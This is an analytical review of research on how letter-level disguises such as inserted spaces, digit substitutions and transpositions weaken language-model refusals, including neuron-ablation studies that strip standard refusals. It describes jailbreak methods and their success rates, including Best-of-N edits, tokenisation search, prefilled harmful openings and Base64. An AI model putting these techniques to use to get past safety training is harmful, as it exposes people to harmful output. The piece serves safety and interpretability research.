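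Li and colleagues tested the program on 270 prompts they had altered themselves. It caught all the prompts with digits in place of letters and 99% of those with odd capitals. It missed many prompts with only a few inserted spaces, catching 30% of those with three, 53% of those with six and all of those with ten. They argue that this matters little because the attacks that reliably flip the gap use at least ten insertions. But eight were enough in the paper's worked example, and their one-word experiment removed many refusals by changing a single word at a time.

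The digit detector can also miss altered words because it requires digits to make up at least 15% of a word. It would catch "gard3n" but miss "gard3ner".

The scan shows that heavy use of these three disguises is very rare in the public data. If the 30,000 examples were a random sample, finding none would put the true share below about 0.01%, with 95% confidence. But the companies behind the tested models keep their safety data private, and public datasets can be poor substitutes. In a pilot study, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. Those models refused only 8% to 17% of harmful prompts, because the preferred answer is often just the less harmful of two.

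Adding fragmented prompts to safety training tests the explanation more directly. This lowered the attack success rate in three of five model families, but only by making the models also refuse many harmless requests.

### The same text with different tokens

A scrambled word has both unfamiliar tokens and letters in the wrong order, and either could weaken refusal. Geh and colleagues isolated the effect of tokens by keeping the text of harmful requests the same and changing only how it was split into tokens. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives high scores to answers that both comply and address the request.

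For one request, Geh and colleagues sampled 16 tokenisations at each distance from the canonical one and generated 32 answers to each. The canonical tokenisation tended to have the lowest score. OLMo 2's scores seemed to rise with distance, while Llama 3's rose and then fell. They suggest that Llama 3 gradually loses the meaning of the request, so at large distances it no longer refuses but can't answer properly either.

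They then searched for tokenisations that made a compliant answer more likely. The average score rose for all three models on all three sets of requests. On AdvBench, it rose from 0.02 for each model to 0.28 for Llama 3, 0.15 for Gemma 2 and 0.21 for OLMo 2.

Since the spelling never changed, this is the best evidence that refusal depends partly on familiar tokens. But even a deliberate search left the AdvBench averages well below 1, so unfamiliar tokens often failed to produce a useful harmful answer.

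### Where the refusal signal breaks

To find which layers produce the gap, Li and colleagues measured how strongly the vector each layer adds to the residual stream favours the leading refusal token over the leading compliance token. These direct effects summed to between 65% and 87% of the total gap. In Qwen 3 4B, most layers pushed towards compliance, but a few late ones pushed harder towards refusal. The last of its 36 layers alone added 53 to the gap.

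They also used activation patching on 20 prompts per model. While the model processed a fragmented prompt, they replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from the clean prompt. They did this after one layer at a time and measured how much of the lost gap returned. The last column of the table shows the layers where recovery increased most from the previous layer, with 95% error margins in percentage points.

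| Model | Layers | Layers favouring refusal | Largest gains from patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 36 | 28–35 | layer 19: 38% ± 21; layer 23: 26% ± 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 22–26 | layer 19: 30% ± 20; layer 15: 16% ± 16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 24–30 | layer 34: over 100%; layer 16: 17% ± 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 20–31 | layer 14: 23% ± 18; layer 13: 18% ± 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 22–31 | layer 9: 20% ± 18; layer 12: 15% ± 16 |

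Li and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal is in roughly the last 30% of layers. This is a fair approximation of the ranges in the third column, which begin between 63% and 79% of the way through the models. However, the layers in a second list, in the paper's appendix, start about halfway through for Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Late layers also affect the output most directly, and the layer that expresses a refusal may not be the one that detects the harm.

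Li and colleagues describe the patching results as "concentrated" in Qwen and Gemma, where one layer restores a large share of the gap, and "distributed" in Llama and Mistral, where the damage passes through many layers. The error margins barely support this distinction. Llama's best layer recovered 23%, give or take 18 points, and Qwen 2.5's recovered 30%, give or take 20. The paper also gives 11% as the most that any layer recovers in the distributed models, but its own table lists 23% and 20%, and elsewhere it applies the 11% limit only to late layers. Li and colleagues present the two patterns as descriptions of five models, and note that they can't separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the training method.

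These results also do not show that the damage from fragmentation occurs in the last 30% of layers, because nine of the ten layers in the last column come before that range.

A more basic problem is that a repeat of the patching, with about ten prompts per model, gave results that don't fit the procedure as described. In Llama, copying the clean stream at the first four layers restored the whole gap, but copying it at layers 25 to 28 restored less than 4%. The opposite should happen, because the logits come from the last position, and copying the clean stream there after the final layer must restore the entire gap. Perhaps the repeat copied the stream at other positions, such as those of the altered words, but the paper describes it as the same procedure. There is reasonable evidence that late layers express the refusal, but little evidence of where fragmentation disrupts it.

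Attention doesn't clearly explain the failure either. On fragmented prompts, late-layer attention to the safety words fell by 11% to 29% in the Qwen and Gemma models but rose by 9% in Llama and 18% in Mistral, though the gap collapsed in all five. Li and colleagues infer that the FFNs carry much of the refusal signal. That is plausible, but the amount of attention a word receives doesn't show what information is passed on from it.

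### Why a lost opening can be enough

Fragmentation may explain why a refusal fails to start, but the model could still refuse one sentence into its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that it often doesn't, because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

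The researchers took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and base models at every token. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the attack success rate against the chat models rose from near zero to over 50% as that beginning grew longer.

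In the reverse experiment, base models had to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama 2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun one, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making those opening words likely.

Qi and colleagues also explain why safety training seldom changes more than the opening of a response. People who write sample answers don't normally start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal gets little practice in recovering from a harmful opening.

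A model may represent its answer as harmful and still keep answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The further an answer had gone, the more clearly the model's internal states at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

### Separating the explanations

Li and colleagues' argument is a specific version of what *Jailbroken* described as mismatched generalisation, in which safety training has incomplete coverage. The older account covers any unfamiliar form of a request, including fragmented words. Its clearest evidence comes from Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When both requests and answers were in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of 32 requests and harmful answers to only 3%. GPT-4, which could read the encoding, gave harmful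 answers to 34%.

Encoding only the request reduced GPT-4's figure to 9%, so much of the effect came from the form of the answer. Shallow alignment would predict this, since an answer in Base64 can't begin with the usual refusal words. When letters were replaced with similar-looking digits, GPT-4 also gave harmful answers to 9% of requests, compared with 3% of unaltered requests, and Claude v1.3 gave none. Light spelling changes evidently did little in a single try. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that combining disguises can take a request beyond what safety training covers, even if a model resists each one alone.

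Hughes and colleagues instead attribute the success of Best-of-N to the variance that random edits add to the input. This account, incomplete coverage and shallow alignment all fit both a falling logit gap and the finding that more tries raise the attack success rate, so other observations are more useful for telling them apart.

If variance were the whole explanation, it shouldn't matter which word is edited. Li and colleagues' one-word experiment suggests that it does matter, though the evidence is less clear for harmful answers than for lost refusals. Hughes and colleagues found that successful prompts, when sent again at temperature 0, tended to work either nearly every time or almost never. The exact edits therefore matter for a given request, even if no type of edit is especially effective in general.

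Best-of-N also succeeds on speech, which is evidence against tokenisation as the explanation, but incomplete coverage and variance can each explain that result. Shallow alignment best explains attacks that leave the request unchanged, such as supplying the start of an answer or adding an extra space to the chat template, which Lin and colleagues found.

The accounts are compatible because they explain different parts of the failure. Unfamiliar tokens can weaken the link between a harmful request and the opening of a refusal. Shallow alignment explains why losing that opening often leads to a harmful answer, and variance explains why repeated attempts eventually find a version that produces one. The claim that missing training examples cause the weakened link remains the weakest part of this explanation.

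### Reasoning before answering

If a model can read a scrambled request but starts its answer too soon, letting it work out the meaning first should help it refuse. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen 3 4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. On 200 altered HarmBench prompts, the ASR fell from 5.5% (11 prompts) without reasoning to 1.5% (3 prompts) with it. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of about 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points, so reasoning probably helped, but by how much is uncertain.

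The published examples insert spaces and replace letters with digits, so they don't test transposition alone. In these examples, the model first writes the damaged words correctly and then identifies the request as harmful. Among 154 reasoning traces, 99% of the refusals contained explicit reasoning about safety.

Writing out the correct word puts its familiar tokens into the text the model reads before it answers. This fits the idea that refusal depends on those tokens. But reasoning also gives the model more computation and a chance to consider safety explicitly, which might reduce harmful answers even to correctly spelled requests. A useful control would have the model restore the spelling without assessing the request.

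Telling models without built-in reasoning to analyse the request first had mixed results. On 50 altered prompts, Mistral 7B's refusal rate rose from 36% to 62%, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 70% to 64%, a drop of only three prompts. Asking a model for analysis evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use that analysis to refuse.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess each conversation and write down a decision before responding. The KL divergence between this model and an unaligned one was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than at the first few tokens. Safety training can therefore act later than the opening words, at least when the model has a place to make its decision.

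## Using transposition to find the neurons behind refusal

When a letter swap weakens a refusal, something inside the model must change with it. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published perturbation probing, a method that uses this change to search for the FFN neurons that help produce the refusal. It compares a prompt with a copy that has letters transposed in its safety words, and gives every neuron a score. The researchers then test the highest-scoring neurons by switching them off. (Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, use a similar name for an unrelated method that fine-tunes a model on a single example and so needs gradients.)

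### From a letter swap to a score

Take the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" and a copy in which "kill" has become "klil". A researcher runs the model once on each version and records the activation of every FFN neuron. Neither run has to produce a full answer, because the method uses only the logits for the first token. The change in a neuron's activation is:

Δa = activation with the swap − activation without it

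Many neurons will change for reasons that have nothing to do with refusal. To find the relevant ones, Liu and colleagues define a logit gap:

F = mean logit of the refusal tokens − mean logit of the affirmation tokens

The refusal tokens include "I" and "Sorry", and the affirmation tokens include "Sure" and "Here". A researcher can also build the lists automatically by generating five answers under each condition and collecting their first tokens. Li and colleagues calculate the gap using the highest logit in each group instead of the mean.

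Using means makes F easy to break into parts. Each logit is the dot product of the final residual stream, h, with the stored vector for that token. The mean logit of a group is therefore the dot product of h with the group's mean vector, which gives:

F = d · h, where d = mean refusal vector − mean affirmation vector

Some models add a constant, but subtracting one run from the other cancels it. The direction d depends only on the model's weights and the two token lists, so it is the same for every prompt.

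The stream h is a running total, to which each neuron adds its output vector w multiplied by its activation a. Taking the dot product of every term in the total with d gives:

F ≈ sum over neurons of (d · w) × a + contributions from attention and the starting vector

The number d · w is the neuron's coupling, c. It is positive if a rise in the neuron's activation favours the refusal tokens and negative if it favours the affirmation tokens. The weights don't change between the two runs, so neither does c. Subtracting the clean run from the altered one, and leaving out the attention terms, gives:

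ΔF ≈ sum over neurons of c × Δa

Each neuron's share of this sum is its importance, I = c × Δa.

The formula applies to activations at the last position in the prompt, where the model computes the logits for the first token of its response. Both runs have the same token from the chat template at that position. Comparing them at earlier positions could match up different words, because a swap can turn one token into four and move every later word three places along.

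### Why a large response is not enough

The table applies the formula to three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Coupling c | Activation, clean | Activation, swapped | Δa | I = c × Δa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| B | −0.2 | 1 | 6 | +5 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | −8 | −0.08 |

Together, the three neurons lower the gap by 2.58. Neuron C responds most strongly to the swap but accounts for only 3% of that reduction, because its output vector has almost no effect on the difference between refusal and affirmation tokens. It might respond to typos, for example. Ranking the neurons by the size of their response would give C, B, A, the reverse of their order of importance.

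A large coupling isn't enough either. If A's activation had stayed at 4 in both runs, its score would be zero. It would still support refusal on both prompts, but it couldn't explain why the swap weakened the refusal.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) give independent evidence that activity alone is a poor guide to which neurons drive refusal. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse more harmful requests by setting selected rows of its weight matrices to zero. Choosing the rows with the largest average activations cut refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%, while choosing rows by tracing the refusal gap back through the network raised refusals to at least 82%. The first method ranked rows by the size of their activations, not by their response to a letter swap, so the result doesn't test Liu and colleagues' formula.

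### What the formula leaves out

Suppose a neuron in layer 20 detects the word "kill" and activates neuron A in layer 30, which then raises the refusal logits. The formula attributes this increase to A. It scores the earlier neuron only on what that neuron's own output vector adds directly to the gap, which may be nothing. The method is therefore better suited to finding neurons that directly raise the refusal logits than to finding neurons that recognise the sensitive word.

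Attention can also change the gap, and if it causes most of the change, even a perfect ranking of FFN neurons explains little. As a warning sign, Liu and colleagues compute a ratio from the last layer:

FFN/Skip = |d · FFN output| ÷ |d · stream entering the layer|

If the FFN contributes 3 to the gap and the incoming stream already contributes 6, the ratio is 0.5. The researchers expect switching off neurons to have more effect when the ratio is high, because the model is then still computing much of the decision in its last layer.

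The final rescaling of the stream is another reason that the formula is approximate. The problem is worse in models such as Google's Gemma, which also rescale each FFN's output before adding it to the stream. For these models, Liu and colleagues replace c with a measured value. They raise and lower the neuron's activation by a small amount e and see how the gap responds:

measured coupling = [F(a + e) − F(a − e)] ÷ 2e

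This includes the neuron's effects through later layers. But it requires two more runs for each neuron, and the result can differ from prompt to prompt.

Adding up scores also assumes that neurons act independently. Suppose that switching off one neuron lowers the gap by 2, switching off another lowers it by 1, and switching off both lowers it by 2.7. The separate effects add up to 3, which overstates the joint effect by 0.3, or 11%. Liu and colleagues use this percentage to test the assumption. They argue that the assumption holds exactly within a layer, because neurons there receive the same input and cannot affect one another. That is true of their activations, but later layers may respond nonlinearly to the combined output, so the effects on the gap need not add up exactly.

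### Why letter swaps suit the purpose

A model's activations reflect many features of a prompt, including its language, topic and grammar. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend comparing prompts that differ in only one feature. For example, comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts of a model that deal with the landmark, and comparing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation reveals the parts that deal with the language.

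Transposition produces a similarly close pair. "How do I klil a Python process?" has the same grammar as the original and differs only in the order of two letters in "kill". The activations of neurons that respond to questions in general, or to the word "Python", should change little, so their scores should stay close to zero.

The edit also needs no optimisation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for its strings, and Li and colleagues searched for the best places to insert spaces, but anyone can swap two letters, and the method needs only forward passes through the model. Liu and colleagues call their choice of edit a heuristic. They believe any change will work if it reverses the decision under study and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. To study other behaviours, they keep the formulas and change the pair of prompts. For example, they use true and false premises to study whether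 a model agrees with a mistaken user, and English and Chinese prompts to study its choice of language.

Adding random noise is another way to disrupt a word. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes a procedure that adds noise to the vectors of important tokens, with a spread three times the normal variation between token vectors. No typed text would produce the resulting vectors. Replacing the tokens with other real tokens avoids this problem, because the altered prompt is still ordinary text. Transposition falls somewhere between these two methods, because people do type transposed words, but the tokeniser may split them into fragments that were rare in the model's training data.

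Transposition's main weakness is that it changes more than keyword recognition. It can add tokens, make the text look odd and hide the word's meaning. Qwen 3 4B, the main model in the probing study, failed to name most of the damaged words in Li and colleagues' comprehension test. Some neurons may therefore change because the model can no longer interpret the request. A useful control would swap letters in a neutral word such as "Python" and exclude the neurons that respond in the same way. Liu and colleagues compare scrambling with two other ways of altering the prompts but report no such control.

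### Cost and causal tests

Scoring takes two forward passes per prompt, however many neurons the model has. Liu and colleagues scored all 350,208 FFN neurons in Qwen 3 4B with 16 harmful prompts, using 32 passes. A high score only suggests what a neuron does, so they then used about 150 more passes to test the top candidates. The whole procedure takes less than ten minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor for a model of this size. For a model with 72 billion parameters, they estimate that their method would need two A100s, while integrated gradients, a common gradient-based method, would need at least eleven. The estimate of eleven assumes 32-bit gradients, but developers routinely compute gradients in 16-bit formats when training models.

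The testing stage has three parts. In the ablation test, the researchers set the output weights of the top neurons to zero and check whether the refusal gap falls. In the patching test, they copy the neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one and check whether the model refuses. In the restoration test, they run the scrambled prompt, reset only these neurons to their values from the unscrambled prompt, and measure how much of the lost gap returns.

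Liu and colleagues use ablation to test whether the neurons are necessary, patching to test whether they are sufficient, and restoration to test whether they account for the whole effect of the scrambling. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why such results are easy to misread. If either of two neurons can trigger a refusal alone, switching off one has no effect, even though both matter. If a refusal needs both, restoring only one does nothing. Models can also compensate for damage. In one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

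Restoration also doesn't show where the refusal signal starts, because a late neuron's clean activation reflects everything that earlier layers passed to it on the clean prompt. If resetting late neurons restores the whole gap, the signal evidently passes through them, but it may have started much earlier.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can put the model in a state that no real prompt produces, because zero isn't a neutral value for a neuron. This warning also appears in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers in RLHF. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the neuron's average activation a slightly better replacement.

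### Other ways to find what a refusal depends on

The simplest alternative to swapping letters is to delete the sensitive word. Deletion certainly removes the keyword, whereas a model may still recognise a scrambled one. But deletion also removes part of the request. "How do I ___ a Python process?" could be about starting a process or stopping one, so a neuron whose activation changes may be responding to the missing meaning rather than the missing keyword. In theory, transposition is therefore more precise, but Liu and colleagues found that replacing safety words with a blank gave a slightly cleaner signal by their own measure. The two edits shared 32 of their top 50 neurons.

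Activation patching can measure a neuron's effect instead of estimating it, by copying the neuron's activation from the scrambled run into the clean run. This includes indirect effects, but each neuron needs its own run. Testing every FFN neuron in Qwen 3 4B on 16 prompts would take about 5.6 million runs, even at a single position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each neuron counted separately at each position.

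Combinations are harder still to study. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account of n interacting components would require testing all 2ⁿ subsets. Its method instead uses gradient descent to learn a ranking of components by importance. This requires training, but the method can learn from a judge's verdicts on whole answers instead of relying on the first token.

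Attribution patching, which Kramár and colleagues study, is a faster approximation to activation patching. It is also the closest relative of perturbation probing:

attribution patching score = Δa × gradient of F with respect to a

Perturbation probing and attribution patching both start with the change in activation between two prompts. Perturbation probing multiplies it by the fixed coupling c, which covers only the neuron's direct route to the output, while attribution patching uses the gradient, which also covers routes through later layers. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component, so perturbation probing saves only the backward pass and the memory for it.

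Suppose a neuron's direct effect on the gap is +1 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −0.9. Its total effect is 0.1, but perturbation probing gives it a score of 1. Attribution patching can also get this neuron wrong. If it overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the total comes to 0.01, and the neuron looks ten times less important than it is. Kramár and colleagues identify such cancellation as one of two main reasons that attribution patching misses important components. The other is that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, while a real change in activation may be large.

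A few exact measurements can reduce such errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. They therefore measure a few components exactly and use the errors they find to correct the other estimates.

Liu and colleagues' claim that gradient methods find neurons that matter for any task, while theirs finds neurons specific to refusal, is too broad. The gradient of the refusal gap already concerns refusal, and the comparison between two prompts does most to separate the refusal neurons from the rest. Multiplying activation by gradient gives a neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.3 a score of 3, even if the letter swap doesn't affect it. Multiplying the gradient by Δa instead would give that neuron a score of zero. Eswar and colleagues get a similar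 benefit by scoring neurons separately on matched harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracting one score from the other.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with plain gradients, gradients multiplied by activations, and integrated gradients, and the best method varied between models. They didn't compare it with attribution patching, so their results can't show whether replacing the gradient with a fixed coupling has any benefit besides lower memory use.

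A ranking can leave out neurons that matter for refusal. Eswar and colleagues compared two attribution methods whose top-ranked rows overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet editing either set made models refuse more. They also warn against trusting a ranking just because it is consistent across samples, since their ranking by activation size was almost perfectly repeatable but still picked the wrong rows.

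### Loose ends in the published method

Liu and colleagues call I the "signed importance", and they say that its sign helps them select neurons that push in a consistent direction. But their algorithm combines the scores from different prompts by taking the root mean square (RMS), which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. Since c is the same for every prompt, this simplifies to:

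RMS of (c × Δa) = |c| × RMS of Δa

The result is never negative, and the sign of c doesn't affect the ranking. A neuron that scores +1 on one prompt and −1 on another ranks the same as one that scores −1 on both. Yet all 20 neurons in the published list of top safety neurons have negative scores, so Liu and colleagues must have worked out the signs another way.

Discarding signs can be sensible. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging so that a neuron's strong but opposite effects on different prompts don't cancel out. But this kind of ranking finds neurons with large effects, which may not be consistent across prompts. Squaring also gives extra weight to outliers. A neuron that scores −4 on one prompt and 0 on three others has an RMS of 2, so it ranks above a neuron that scores −1.5 on all four, which has an RMS of 1.5.

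The paper also says in one place that neurons with negative coupling push towards compliance, and in another calls them "amplifiers" that suppress compliance. Either can be true, because a neuron's contribution to the gap is c × a, and activations in these models can be negative. Neuron B in the table contributes −0.2 × 1 = −0.2 on the clean prompt, a slight push towards compliance. Another neuron with the same coupling, whose activation goes from −6 to −1, contributes −0.2 × −6 = +1.2 on the clean prompt and so supports refusal. Both activations rise by 5, so both neurons get a score of −1.0.

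The difference matters in the ablation test. Ignoring indirect effects, switching off neuron B on the clean prompt would raise the gap by 0.2, while switching off the other neuron would lower it by 1.2. The score measures how a neuron helps explain the effect of the swap, not how much the original refusal depends on it. To predict the effect of an ablation, Liu and colleagues use c multiplied by the clean activation instead of I.

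The definition of the gap is also unclear. The formula for F averages the logits in each group, but the caption of one results table calls the gap "max-pooled", which would mean taking the highest logit in each group. The two versions can have opposite signs. If "I" has a logit of 18, "Sorry" 8, and "Sure" and "Here" 14 each, the gap between the highest logits is +4 and the gap between the means is −1. The derivation of I requires a single direction d for all prompts, which only the version with means gives. Eswar and colleagues' paper has the same inconsistency, with a maximum in the text and a mean in the algorithm.

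The FFN/Skip ratio has a similar problem. Its formula includes only the last layer's FFN output, but Liu and colleagues later say the ratio measures the layer's total contribution, including signals carried by attention, and that an FFN-only version predicted less well. Anyone who follows the printed formula may therefore get different values from theirs.

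## What the neuron probe found and how far it can be trusted

Liu and colleagues first applied their probe to Qwen 3 4B, using 16 harmful prompts from categories including weapons, fraud and hacking. They kept the 50 highest-scoring of the model's 350,208 FFN neurons (0.014%). Most of the 50 are in the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Higher activation raises the refusal score for 22 of these neurons and lowers it for the other 28.

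They then ran their three causal tests on these neurons.

| Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | switch off the 50 neurons on harmful prompts | refusal gap falls by 64% |
| Control | switch off 50 random neurons in the same layers | gap rises by 0.2% |
| Control | switch off 50 random neurons in early layers | gap falls by 0.7% |
| Sufficiency | copy the 50 activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones | reproduces 89.5% of the gap; 6 of 6 harmless prompts refused |
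| Restoration | reset the 50 neurons to their clean values on scrambled prompts | recovers 107.7% of the gap |

About a third of the gap survived the necessity test, so other parts of the model also favour refusal.

In the sufficiency test, the neurons caused a refusal on all six harmless prompts, but with so few prompts the true rate could be as low as 54%.

For the restoration test, suppose the gap is 10 on a clean prompt and 4 after the swap. Full restoration would return it to 10, and 107.7% would raise it to about 10.5. The overshoot may have occurred because the swap also pushed other parts of the model slightly towards refusal, and this push remained after the reset. The test suggests that almost all of the swap's effect on the gap passes through the 50 neurons, though it may begin in earlier layers.

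The random controls are weaker than they look because the probe selects neurons partly for output vectors that point towards refusal or compliance tokens. Switching those neurons off is likely to change the gap, while most random neurons have little influence on those tokens. A stricter control would use neurons that contribute just as much to the gap but don't respond to the swap. Liu and colleagues also list no random controls for the sufficiency and restoration tests.

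Their most precise result has a similar limitation. On the 16 prompts, they predicted how far switching off the 50 neurons would move the final stream along the refusal direction, and came within 3.7% of the measured change. But late neurons add their output almost directly to the final stream, so this mainly confirms that the sum is accurate and doesn't show what the neurons detect.

### New prompts

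The researchers next switched off neurons on 200 HarmBench prompts that they hadn't used to find them.

| Neurons switched off | Fall in refusal gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 39.7% |
| 50 | 56.6% |
| 100 | 64.3% |
| 200 | 71.3% |

The effect of the 50 neurons therefore carries over to new prompts. The selection was also stable, since 47 of the 50 neurons were the same when Liu and colleagues ran the search separately on two random halves of the prompts.

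The order within the 50 is less reliable. Switching off the top ten neurons had almost no effect on the gap for the new prompts, while switching off the next ten lowered it by another 38 percentage points. But switching off the top ten in the same model lowered the gap by 56.2% in a comparison with gradient methods. Liu and colleagues don't explain this difference or say which prompts the comparison used.

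The size of the main effect also varies. Liu and colleagues attribute the 56.6–64% range to differences between prompt sets. But another of their analyses, with the original 16 prompts and the same number of neurons, gives 49.2%. That analysis calculates the gap from the highest logit in each group instead of the mean, which may explain the lower figure.

### Wording or decision

Liu and colleagues switched off the 50 neurons and collected answers to 520 AdvBench requests, because a smaller refusal gap doesn't show what the model will write. They report that 80% of the answers changed form, but the model complied harmfully in only three, all with disclaimers.

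| Change in the answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal became a warning | 296 | 57% |
| Standard refusal became unclear | 96 | 18% |
| Refusal became compliance | 3 | 0.6% |
| Refusal became firmer | 7 | 1.3% |

(The listed changes add up to 77%, slightly less than the reported 80%.)

A typical answer originally began "I'm unable to assist with that request". With the neurons off, it began by calling the requested act illegal and unethical, and still gave no instructions. The warnings continued even with 500 neurons off. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control how the model words a refusal, not whether it refuses. In their account, safety training adds a thin layer of standard phrases over a more robust tendency to warn about harm, which the model learned in pretraining.

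Another of their results seems to contradict the idea that the neurons affect only wording. The unaltered model refused 14 of the 16 prompts used to find the neurons. With the 50 neurons off, the model complied with 12 of those 14 within the first 60 tokens. With 1,000 neurons off, it complied with all 14.

The most likely explanation is that "compliance" has two meanings. For the 520 answers, it means harmful content, with warnings in a separate category, but Liu and colleagues never define it for the 14 prompts. If it means only that the standard refusal phrases are missing, a warning also counts as compliance. By that definition, about 76% of the 520 answers changed from refusal to something else, which is consistent with 12 out of 14. By the strict definition, the rate is 0.6%, so we would expect fewer than one harmful answer among the 14, or only two or three compliant answers if every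 unclear answer also counted.

The 14 prompts were not a random sample. They were used to find the neurons, so the neurons may affect them unusually strongly, but that alone probably can't explain such a large difference. The broad definition also fits the claim that warnings are robust, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with all 14 answers being compliant.

The strict count also has problems, because Liu and colleagues don't say who or what assigned the labels, and some labels seem to depend on small differences in phrasing. They classify an answer that begins "I am unable to provide information" as unclear, but one that begins "I cannot provide information" as a refusal. This difference in wording accounts for the seven refusals that supposedly became firmer, all in reply to requests about suicide.

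Some of the 96 unclear answers begin to do what the user asked. For example, when asked to deny climate change, the altered model wrote a title and the opening of an article. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this category is more worrying than the warnings, and note that some answers changed course after starting this way. A judge who read the full answers might find more than three harmful ones. If all 96 counted as harmful, the total would be 99, or 19%.

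In a further experiment, the researchers searched separately for neurons at each of the first four tokens of a typical refusal. Switching off only the first-token set made Qwen 3 4B comply with 6 of 16 prompts, and switching off all four sets made it comply with 15. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 14 of 16 prompts when one set alone was switched off, but with only one when all four were. Again, the researchers don't define compliance, and they don't explain why switching off all four sets had so much less effect on Llama than switching off one.

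The gap alone cannot settle the question, because it covers only the tokens on its two lists. Many of the warnings open with the name of the act, such as "Hacking", which is on neither list, so the gap can stay positive while the model writes something other than a standard refusal. Liu and colleagues report that the sign of the gap correctly predicted 94% to 100% of responses to harmful prompts, but always predicting refusal would also score well on models that refuse most harmful prompts. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure on Qwen 3 1.7B and describes it as a lexical margin, not a measure of whether the completed answer is safe.

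Two other teams tested refusal neurons without scrambling any letters. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that accept both text and images. In each model, they found 48 to 130 neurons that affect refusals of harmful text. They suppressed these neurons and measured refusals using both a list of 17 standard phrases and GPT-4o as a judge. The judge counted an answer containing only warnings as a refusal, so it could distinguish a change in wording from a change in decision.

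| Model | Fall in refusals, phrase list | Fall in refusals, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 22.5 points | 21.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 18.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 28.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5 points | 2.0 points |

In the 2B model, nearly all of the lost refusals were changes of decision, while in the 32B model and Gemma, most were changes of wording. The result also depends on the questions, since on a second set of 472 requests the two measures fell by almost the same amount for Gemma. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports neurons in seven models, including Qwen 3 4B, that affect whether a model refuses at all, as rated by two judge models.

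Liu and colleagues' interpretation is therefore plausible for the 50 neurons they found in Qwen 3 4B, but it doesn't hold for refusal neurons in general. Having the same judge assess the answers to both the 14 and the 520 prompts would be a direct way to resolve the contradiction in their results.

### Other models

Liu and colleagues repeated the probe on other model families. Switching off the top 50 neurons lowered the gap by 61% in Qwen 3 4B and by 39% in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. It had no effect in Gemma 2 9B or Gemma 4.

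They attribute the result for Gemma 2 to the way it rescales each layer's output, which they believe shields the refusal signal. But in the same model, switching off neurons linked to agreement with a mistaken user lowered the corresponding gap by 58%. Rescaling applies to both behaviours, so it can't be the full explanation. The probe may also have picked the wrong neurons, because its standard formula is known to produce false positives in models that rescale this way.

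The FFN/Skip ratio, which compares the last layer's contribution with the signal entering that layer, is meant to predict how well ablation (switching off neurons) will work. Across 13 models, it explained 81% of the variation in ablation's effect on refusal. But ablation had the same effect in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, whose ratios are 0.62 and 0.20. The same appendix also lists two different ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.22 and 0.36.

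The table compares the probe with the best of three gradient methods on six models. Each figure is the change in the gap after the neurons selected by that method were switched off. A more negative figure means a larger effect.

| Model | 10 neurons, gradient | 10 neurons, probe | 50 neurons, gradient | 50 neurons, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | −2.1% | +4.5% | −31.6% | −29.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | −40.7% | −56.2% | −51.7% | −61.2% |
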